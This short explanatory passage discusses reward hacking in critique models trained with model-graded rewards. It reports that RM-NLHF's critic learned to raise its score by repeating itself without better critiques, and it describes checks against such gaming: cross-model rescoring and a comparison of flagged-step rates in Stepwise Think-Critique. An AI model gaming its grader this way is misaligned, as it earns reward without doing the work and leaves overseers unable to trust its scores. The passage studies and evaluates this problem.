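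When a model does the grading, a critic can also learn to raise its score without giving better critiques, as Wang and colleagues found when RM-NLHF's judge began repeating itself. Kim and colleagues checked for a milder form of this by having Claude Opus 4.8 rescore 800 revisions made during training. Opus picked the same best critique as the original judge for 89.5% of the prompts. So the reward doesn't depend on one model's quirks, but both models could still give high scores to the same superficial features.

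*Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025), which trains one model to reason and critique each step, reports no sign of such gaming. The model marked 23% of its steps as wrong, close to the estimated true share of 19%, so it wasn't approving or rejecting everything. However, the similar percentages don't show that it marked the right steps.
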